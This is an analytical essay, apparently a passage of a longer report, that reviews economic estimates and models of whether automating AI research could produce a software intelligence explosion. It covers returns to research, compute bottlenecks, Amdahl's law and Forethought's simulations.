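| Gemini 4 Carbon, low effort | 55.1% | 66.8% |

Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points in mathematics from reasoning for longer, but only 3 in vision. The reinforcement learning that sped up progress from 2024 mainly produces long chains of reasoning, so in this case its benefits hardly carry over to vision. A model that misreads a picture at the start can't correct the mistake by reasoning for longer.

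But the weak abilities in an uneven profile can still be improving from one model to the next. The later GPT and Claude models in the table improved more in vision than in mathematics. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this came from transfer or from more training on images. Weak vision may not matter much for the feedback loop, since most AI research consists of text and code. It would matter more for what the loop could produce outside research.

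### From mathematics to AI research

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where AI has suddenly become very productive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research will be next. In both fields, a system can make progress by trying a huge number of ideas and combining results from neighbouring areas. The transformer, for instance, combined known ideas, and Patel cites an AI researcher who thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

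In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that AI's success at proof may not extend to the rest of mathematics, where the deeper work is choosing which questions to ask and inventing new fields. There is little evidence so far that AI can do either. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of proved conjectures is of little use to them if it leads to no new ideas. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if no one can explain why.

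This is a good answer to Ord's point, but it doesn't address how hard it is to check ideas. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and will almost never approve a wrong one. Checking a training method takes an experiment, and the results of a small experiment may not hold for a large model. Suppose a system proposes 4,000 ideas, 40 of which would help, and small experiments approve 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. They would approve 32 good ideas and 198 bad ones, so only about 14% of the approved ideas would help.

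Repeating the test on the 230 ideas that passed raises the share of good ideas to about 72%. So if errors are random, unreliable tests slow research but don't stop it. Systematic errors are worse, because repetition doesn't remove them. Repeating the scaling experiments of 2020, for example, would have led to the same mistaken advice on model size. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with designing new architectures.

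Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hardest part of AI research, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't satisfy by cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss, and that others could include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

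Pretraining loss is easy to check, but it can miss a lot of progress, as OpenAI's own record shows. The video game test is closer to what people mean by intelligence, though a developer who optimised for it could end up with a model that had just learned how video games tend to work. Researchers would still have to judge when a measure had stopped tracking what they cared about, and people would have less chance to notice this as AI systems took over more of the research.

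Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, cites a benchmark of research taste in which a model designs experiments to improve another system. Better designs reach the same result with less computing power. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. In another test, models rate over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and researchers compare the models' ratings with experts'. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts on this test in the first half of 2028.

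Both results are evidence against the view that AI improves only where answers are easy to check. But the first benchmark tests research taste on problems whose results a program can measure quickly, and the second rewards agreement with experts, who may be wrong about new ideas. Neither tests whether a model can pick a research direction that produces useful results only after a year. Todd accepts that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

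Patel also relies on the second way gains can spread, in which a researcher with narrow expertise discovers a general method. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the method proved useful in many other fields. Patel adds that most improvements in public pretraining data came from better filtering and better artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

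These examples show that AI research can produce general methods, but they are a selection of successes. Many improvements, such as faster code for a particular chip, make training cheaper without adding a new kind of ability. And a general method may still need material from each field, as it did for logic puzzles and tables in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Much of what a video editor knows about a client's preferences isn't written down, so a model would have to learn it on the job from a few corrections. A training method that made this possible would remove much of the need for transfer, because a model could learn each new skill as it worked. Todd thinks searching for such a method is probably itself a task with checkable results.

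## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They use data from years when people did the work to find out whether r exceeds the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out a recent case. The growth rates are in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a quantity that doubles every year grows by 0.69. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by 0.86, or 2.4-fold. The result is

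r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of research input made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and a factor of 2 (r = 1) would be enough to keep the loop going at a steady pace. But the 95% range for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1. In Tadepalli's model, an r above 1 is not enough, because AI must also take over new research tasks quickly.

### Falling research productivity in other industries

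Economists have studied the same ratio in industries with longer records. The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

This implies a high r, although it sounds like evidence for a low one. To keep chips improving at the same pace, the industry needed 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, which is about four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled more than 21 times over those 43 years, so r was about 5. Forethought reports similar figures, about 5 for graphics processors and 7 for computing hardware in general, though it warns that both may be somewhat too high. Despite the high r, chip progress did not accelerate, because better chips did not add researchers and the industry had to hire them.

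The returns are much lower for the US economy as a whole. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate of 0.32 from Bloom's team and reports 0.25 from its own repeat of the calculation. At 0.32, doubling research raises productivity by about 25%.

### Estimates for software

The open-source chess program Stockfish has unusually good records, for software, of how fast it improved and how much work that took. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds and count the tests they run on proposed changes. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used these records in a 2024 paper that Epoch AI summarises.

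They converted Elo points into efficiency using the known relation between Stockfish's rating and its computing time. If doubling the computing time adds 60 points, for example, an update that adds 6 points is worth a tenth of a doubling, or a 7% gain in efficiency. With the number of tests as the research input, they estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so even with the best data available, it's unclear whether r for chess is above or below 1. The number of tests is also a better measure of experiments than of people's work.

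For four other fields, the team had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people publishing relevant papers. It started with a wide range of plausible values for r and used these data to narrow it. A single growth rate narrows the range very little, and one data point is not enough to test how well the model fits. The central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because its data are better.

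Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, started from these results and added a rough comparison for algorithms in general. Between 1970 and 2014, US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, while the typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson then argued that measures of training efficiency miss a lot. Better post-training and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. These ranges are judgements, and the two possible doublings rest on far less data than the figures they multiply.

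Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives the main estimate for language models, 1.89. It uses the number of papers on language processing and deep learning as the research input. The same method gave 1.26 for computer vision.

| Source | Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
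| Forethought | Several fields | Mostly numbers of researchers | None | 1 to 4 (best guess) |
| Forethought | Several fields, hardware fixed | Mostly numbers of researchers | None | 0.5 to 2 (best guess) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Staff at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

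The central estimates are fairly close together, but they are not independent. Several use the same kind of paper count, the same growth equation and overlapping data on efficiency, so a mistake in any of these would affect most of the estimates in the table. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it depends on the assumption that paper counts track the research that improved those models.

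### What counts as research input

That assumption is doubtful because ideas move between fields. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network, owe a great deal to work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language would leave that work out, but counting all of computer vision would include a lot of research that never helped language models.

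Staff numbers have a similar problem. AI companies use results from universities and from one another, so the research behind their models has probably grown more slowly than their own staff. Slower growth in the denominator would make r higher. A company's headcount also includes people who do no research, and Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and role.

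Staff can also grow at a different rate from cumulative research, which is the input in the definition of r. Suppose a company's staff had long grown by 20% a year and then began to grow 2.4-fold a year. Over the next three years, its cumulative research would grow by about 0.43 log points a year, about half as fast as its staff. An analyst who divided by staff growth would get about half the true value of r. This could affect estimates for AI companies, because much of their rapid hiring came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

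Computing power for experiments is a research input too, and including it pushes the estimate down. Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting each input's growth by its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put the share of computing power at about two-thirds, its growth at 1.3 log points a year and staff growth at 0.85. Total input then grows by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year.

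With this input, Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. The input still leaves out the computing power used to run AI systems as research assistants, for which Cunningham's team found no public data. An analyst could instead start from total research spending and adjust it for price changes, but no existing price index suits a budget in which computing gets much cheaper every year and salaries don't.

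### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the numerator, efficiency growth, vary even more. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about efficiency growth contributes about four times as much as uncertainty about input growth to the overall uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion.

The most widely used figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining halved every 8.4 months, with a range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead tracked the falling price of running models with public weights that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a 3.2-fold improvement a year. This is closer to the quantity used in the growth equations, because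 the computing power needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed number of chips. But the estimate covers few models and a short period.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This differs from the 2024 study's estimate partly because that study covered only pretraining.

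The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares models from 2023 to 2025 and finds yearly gains of 16-fold to 60-fold. It follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power so far. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms. The objection is strong because if the first model to reach some level is wasteful, any ordinary model that matches it a year later will look like a great advance.

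### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and other colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raised a more basic problem, which is that most of the measured gain in efficiency depends on how much computing power is used. They retrained older designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. Their figures imply that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. This is the product of a 2,700-fold gain from changes that help more as computing power grows and a 2.6-fold gain from changes that help equally at every scale.

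The largest of these changes was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers. The other main change was the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay that draws on this research, notes that the transformer's advantage keeps growing as developers scale up. So the measured efficiency gain depends partly on how much hardware researchers have, and in a software intelligence explosion the amount of hardware would stop growing.

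The next table shows several of these growth rates divided by three measures of research input. The periods don't match exactly, so the results show how sensitive r is to the choice of data and are not new estimates of r.

| Measure of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | r with staff across the sector (growing 23% a year) | r with staff at leading companies (2.4-fold) | r with staff and computing power (3.2-fold) |
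|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All gains found by retraining old designs | 2.2-fold | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Computing power for pretraining | 2.7-fold | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Price of running a model | 3.2-fold | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Benchmark scores | 6-fold | 8.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

r ranges from 0.1 to almost 9, depending on the choice. The lowest row is too pessimistic as a forecast, because developers with today's hardware could still discover methods that work well at today's scale. It would be right only if every discovery that depends on scale needed more hardware than developers already have.

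Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that algorithms that help more in larger training runs weaken the case for an explosion, but thinks the effect is small if companies measure progress every few months. In Davidson's invented example, a design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold in one of 10²⁵. An analyst who compares old and new methods only at the larger scale credits researchers with the whole fourfold gain, although most of it came from added computing power. Frequent measurement largely avoids this error because the benefit changes little between measurements. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the benefit rises steadily between the two scales, it rises by only about 4% in three months.

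This argument is a good defence of the records that companies may hold, but a weaker one of the published estimates, because several of them compare methods across a decade in which computing power grew enormously. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

### What Anthropic's figures add

In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude were typically too high. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer.

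If outsiders overestimated that computing power, they probably underestimated efficiency. Suppose an analyst overestimated a new model's computing power threefold but had the right figure for a model from two years earlier. Correcting the mistake would add 0.55 log points a year to estimated efficiency growth, raising an r of 1.07 to 1.7. Cunningham and colleagues had already named uncertain figures for training since 2024 as the main weakness in the efficiency data.

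Kaplan's statement still doesn't provide a value for r. It gives no growth rate for research input. It also concerns the computing power used to train finished models, while most of a company's research computing power may go to experiments. Cunningham's team cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So better algorithms may have produced most of the recent gains, but researchers may have needed growing computing power to find those algorithms.

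### Whether computing power deserves the credit

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to think that existing estimates of r are too high. They come from a period when computing power grew very fast, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. Epoch AI also notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, as one would expect if new hardware keeps making new algorithms possible.

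Ho and Whitfill made a simple correction by assuming that the importance of each input matches its share of spending, so that research output depends one-third on labour and two-thirds on computing power for experiments. In a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows, so only a third of the measured returns remain. Their estimate of r falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Under this assumption, the uncorrected r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate.

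The correction may be too severe, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If doubling efficiency halves that requirement, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Forethought adds that researchers can learn a lot from small runs. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But greater efficiency helps less if researchers must test ideas at the largest scale their resources allow, since each of those experiments uses as much computing power as before.

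Forethought also identifies a problem that saving compute would not solve. Each increase in computing power has let researchers work at a new scale, where they could still make easy discoveries. With fixed hardware, they would have no new scales to explore, and returns might fall faster than they did in the past. Forethought uses the lower range of 0.5 to 2 to try to account for these effects, and this range includes values both above and below the threshold.

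### From human researchers to AI researchers

Even an accurate average of past returns could be a poor guide once AI does the research. Economists built and tested the growth equation on economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. The number of staff at AI companies has already grown far faster, and the number of AI systems doing research could grow faster still. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, the equation predicts any amount of progress within five minutes, although experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

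The estimates also mix different kinds of efficiency. The equation uses the compute needed to run a model, but the figures for computer vision measure training compute, and those for reinforcement learning measure how much practice a system needs. Epoch AI therefore warns that an r of 1 doesn't always mark a real threshold in these fields. Efficiency in training and in running models may have improved at similar rates, but researchers have little evidence that the returns to research are the same for both.

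Tadepalli uses staff numbers to measure research effort, assuming that AI supplied only a small share of it in the years behind the estimate. As AI does more of the work, staff numbers will leave out a growing part of the effort, and r will look higher than it is. This could greatly affect how to interpret the sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain found in 2026. If algorithms caused most of that fall, the usual calculation would give a much higher r than before. The returns might have risen, but the same result could occur if AI had added uncounted effort or OpenAI had released a backlog of earlier work.

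### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill conclude that analysts have learned most of what they can from existing records and would now learn more from experiments. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Suppose teams with eight times the computing power make twice as much progress. Three doublings of computing power would then produce one doubling of progress, an elasticity of about one-third. That would be half the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill assumed based on spending, and their correction to r would be much smaller.

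In ordinary company data, the best researchers may get the most computing power. A trial that assigned computing power at random would remove that bias, though it would have to keep teams from copying one another's discoveries. It would measure the effect of computing power over only a few months, so researchers would learn little from it about how much harder research gets after several doublings of efficiency. They need a long record of effort and results, like the one for Stockfish, to learn that.

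Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed supply of chips would limit research much less. Testing this at the frontier takes as much computing power as training a frontier model, and only a few companies have that much.

A third proposal, to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, has already led to an experiment with small training runs. Patel and Han found that public data contributed more than model designs to progress between 2019 and 2025. If the two gains multiply, efficiency in those runs rose about 1.9-fold a year. The split matters for r because the gains from data may not come from research alone. AI researchers could write better filtering programs on fixed hardware, but gains from buying new material or paying human experts would depend on spending that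 a count of researchers leaves out.

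## What limits the feedback loop, and the forecasts that follow

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research project ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, eight for the first part and 20 for the second, so it goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never go more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

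Once AI is fast, widening the range of work it can do helps more than making it even faster. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 3.6. Making it ten times faster again on that 80% raises the overall speed-up to 4.8, while extending the original tenfold speed-up to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3.

Slow parts of the research process could therefore stop a feedback loop even where past data put r above 1. The most likely bottlenecks are tasks that only people can do and experiments that need scarce computing power.

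### Replacing computing power with labour

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its parts in fixed proportions. Researchers can often use more of one input to save another. A team that is short of computing power can think harder about which experiments to run, or test its ideas on smaller models. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do this. Economists usually write research output, R, as

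R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the labour of people and AI systems together, and γ is the weight on computing power. The formula is easiest to understand when σ is 0.5, because it then becomes

R = 1 / (γ/K + (1−γ)/L).

If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the second fraction approaches zero and R approaches 1/γ. With equal weights, this limit is 2, so unlimited AI labour would only double research output. For any σ below 1, output is capped at K/γ^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows research output with equal weights and fixed computing power, starting from 1.

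| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.9 caps progress at a level so high that the cap makes little difference at first. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour adds almost no progress after the first tenfold increase.

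In a software intelligence explosion only L grows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this loop runs away. In the notation of Jones's equation, where λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, just as if labour were the only input.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1−γ)λ must exceed β, which is harder to satisfy.
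- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

Progress can still accelerate for a while when σ is below 1. With equal weights, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, it accelerates until labour has grown about 21-fold if σ is 0.9, but only until labour has grown by 40% if σ is 0.5.

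### Evidence from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants the cheapest mix of inputs will use more computing power per employee as computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The strength of this response reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and c is the price of a unit of computing power. If computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages and companies respond by using four times as much of it per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value labour and computing power are good substitutes, and nothing caps the loop.

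This calculation treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in every year. But if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more computing power as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

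Both results come from the same data. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages over the period, but training runs grew so much that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

Smaller experiments only partly solve the problem. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can do a thousand times as many. That raises research output once, but σ doesn't change and further gains from labour are still capped. To keep raising the cap, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs.

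Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. On that assumption, the number of frontier experiments never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power that year, which implies a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the published data don't show whether it did.

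The estimate of 2.58 uses better data but a weaker specification. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should have left σ about the same. Companies may also have bought more chips because larger models worked better, rather than because chips got cheaper. The data are therefore compatible both with a loop that computing power does not cap and with one that stalls almost immediately.

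### Training time and parallel work

Some research takes time no matter how many chips and researchers a company has. Every training run includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. A large group of AI researchers also has to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results.

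In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the total supply of research inputs, and the amount that existing methods of dividing and coordinating work can absorb. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work together, are an example of a technology that raises the second. Even when r is above 1, the outcome depends on how fast such methods improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual prediction of an explosion holds.
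- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, the explosion takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. But researchers have hardly studied how fast methods of parallel work improve, and we can't infer it from past values of r if a shortage of researchers was the usual bottleneck.

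Eth and Davidson responded to the problem of training time by arguing that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how much this would slow the feedback loop. Suppose that if training took no time, the pace of progress would double after every five doublings of software. Developers must also halve the length of training each time the pace doubles, which takes one more doubling of software, so the pace doubles after every six instead. Including this adjustment in the paper's simulations hardly changed the results.

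The reply works well for moderate speed-ups. If progress became eight times as fast, a 90-day training run would have to shrink to about 11 days. If it became a thousand times as fast, the run would have to shrink to about two hours. So training time is a weak objection to forecasts of several years of progress in one year, but a much stronger objection to forecasts of a singularity.

### Why AI labour must become both broader and cheaper

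Growth equations usually treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's paper of October 2026 instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Better AI technology then raises two quantities:

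- Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- Efficiency is how much output AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

A model that starts writing better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, not more capable, because it could already do the task. Computing power here means the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli keeps the number of chips and the number of people fixed.

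Research needs output from all the tasks, and σ now measures how easily output on one can replace output on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output can't exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. If σ is 0 and AI can do 80% of the tasks, the limit is five times L, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which raises the limit to about 62 times L.

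The next table applies the full formula to a company with 100 human researchers. One unit of AI labour does as much work as one person on any task AI can do, and the results are in the same unit.

| AI labour | Research output if AI can do 80% of tasks | Research output if AI can do 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 9,100 |
| 100,000 | 5,200 | 51,000 |
| Unlimited | 6,200 | 217,000 |

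If AI can do 80% of research tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research output only about fivefold, because people can't keep up on the remaining 20%. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If AI labour stays constant and the share of tasks AI can do rises from 80% to 95%, output rises by only about a tenth, because the same labour has to cover more tasks. Together, the two changes raise output more than 50-fold.

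Tadepalli turns this into two conditions for progress to keep accelerating. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the limit that human tasks impose. Efficiency returns, which are r applied to the cost of running AI, measure how many times the labour supply doubles. Capability returns measure how many times the limit doubles. Both must exceed 1, and in the long run the lower of the two determines the pace of progress.

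### From time horizons to capability returns

Nobody has published a list of all AI research tasks and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizons. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. It also requires an estimate of how much work lies in tasks of each length, which Tadepalli infers from the times skilled people took to complete 96 METR tasks. On this basis, each doubling of the time horizon moves about 60% of the remaining human work to AI.

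The time horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46% of this to software, because computing power would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. With 1.31 as the exponent that converts a longer time horizon into a smaller share of human work, and 0.86 as the yearly growth of research input, the capability returns are

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

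or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Each doubling of research raises the limit from human tasks about 11-fold.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
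| Both | | | 49% |

Both conditions for a software intelligence explosion were met in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, and it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by how fast efficiency grew, the share with an explosion rose from 0% in the slowest fifth to 85% in the fastest. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

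The capability estimate assumes that METR's tests resemble the work of AI companies. If long tasks are more common in real research, each doubling of the time horizon moves less work to AI. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range for this input, each doubling moves 30% instead of 60%, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. The returns fall by a similar amount if output on one task can't replace any output on another. With both assumptions, they fall to about 0.5, so the capability condition holds with either pessimistic assumption alone but not with both.

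Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If computing power is as hard to replace as in the less favourable of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, research could stall even with both returns above 1. And the calculation doesn't account separately for abilities beyond those of the best people. It treats an AI system with much better judgement about what to study only as a more efficient worker on that task, though that judgement might save a great deal of effort on other tasks.

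### Forethought's simulation of full automation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with AI that can do all AI research, which is where Tadepalli's ends. They assume the developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress means the average yearly gain from software and hardware combined in recent years, although the simulation keeps hardware fixed.

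The result depends mainly on three inputs:

- Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast when AI takes over, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a ceiling.

Forethought credits software with half of recent progress, so three years of overall AI progress equal six years of progress from software alone. A sixfold speed-up would produce that in a year even if the pace never rose again. The range for the first input directly gives the chance of a speed-up at least that large. The table compares such calculations with the results of the full simulation.

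| Progress at recent rates | Time taken | Full simulation | First jump only, then a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | Up to a year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | Up to a year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | Up to four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | Up to four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, compounding barely changes the probabilities, because the simulations that speed up and those that slow down roughly cancel out. It matters much more over four months, when it doubles the chance of making three years of progress and is the only way to make ten. The headline figure of 60% is therefore mostly a forecast about the initial jump, so someone could accept it while doubting that intelligence gains compound.

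The size of that jump depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, with equal weights on the two, and λ = 0.6 for researchers working in parallel. Thirty times as many researchers then raise the pace 2.8-fold, and thirtyfold faster thinking raises it 5.5-fold, so together they raise it about 15-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double the pace of software progress, so three years of progress could not happen in one.

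Survey answers provide some independent support for a large jump. Other researchers asked five AI researchers how much such an AI workforce would speed up progress. The answers ranged from twofold to twentyfold and averaged about fivefold. Since software accounts for half of progress, a fivefold speed-up overall corresponds to a tenfold speed-up of software. The surveyed researchers know how often they wait for experiments, but none of them has worked with 900 times as much labour on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 for the software speed-up to be conservative.

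The limit on software improvement is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, software could improve about 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do. They put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude, then add another four to ten because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner. It gets little data for its size, much of what it learns is irrelevant to research, and evolution had to build it from living cells.

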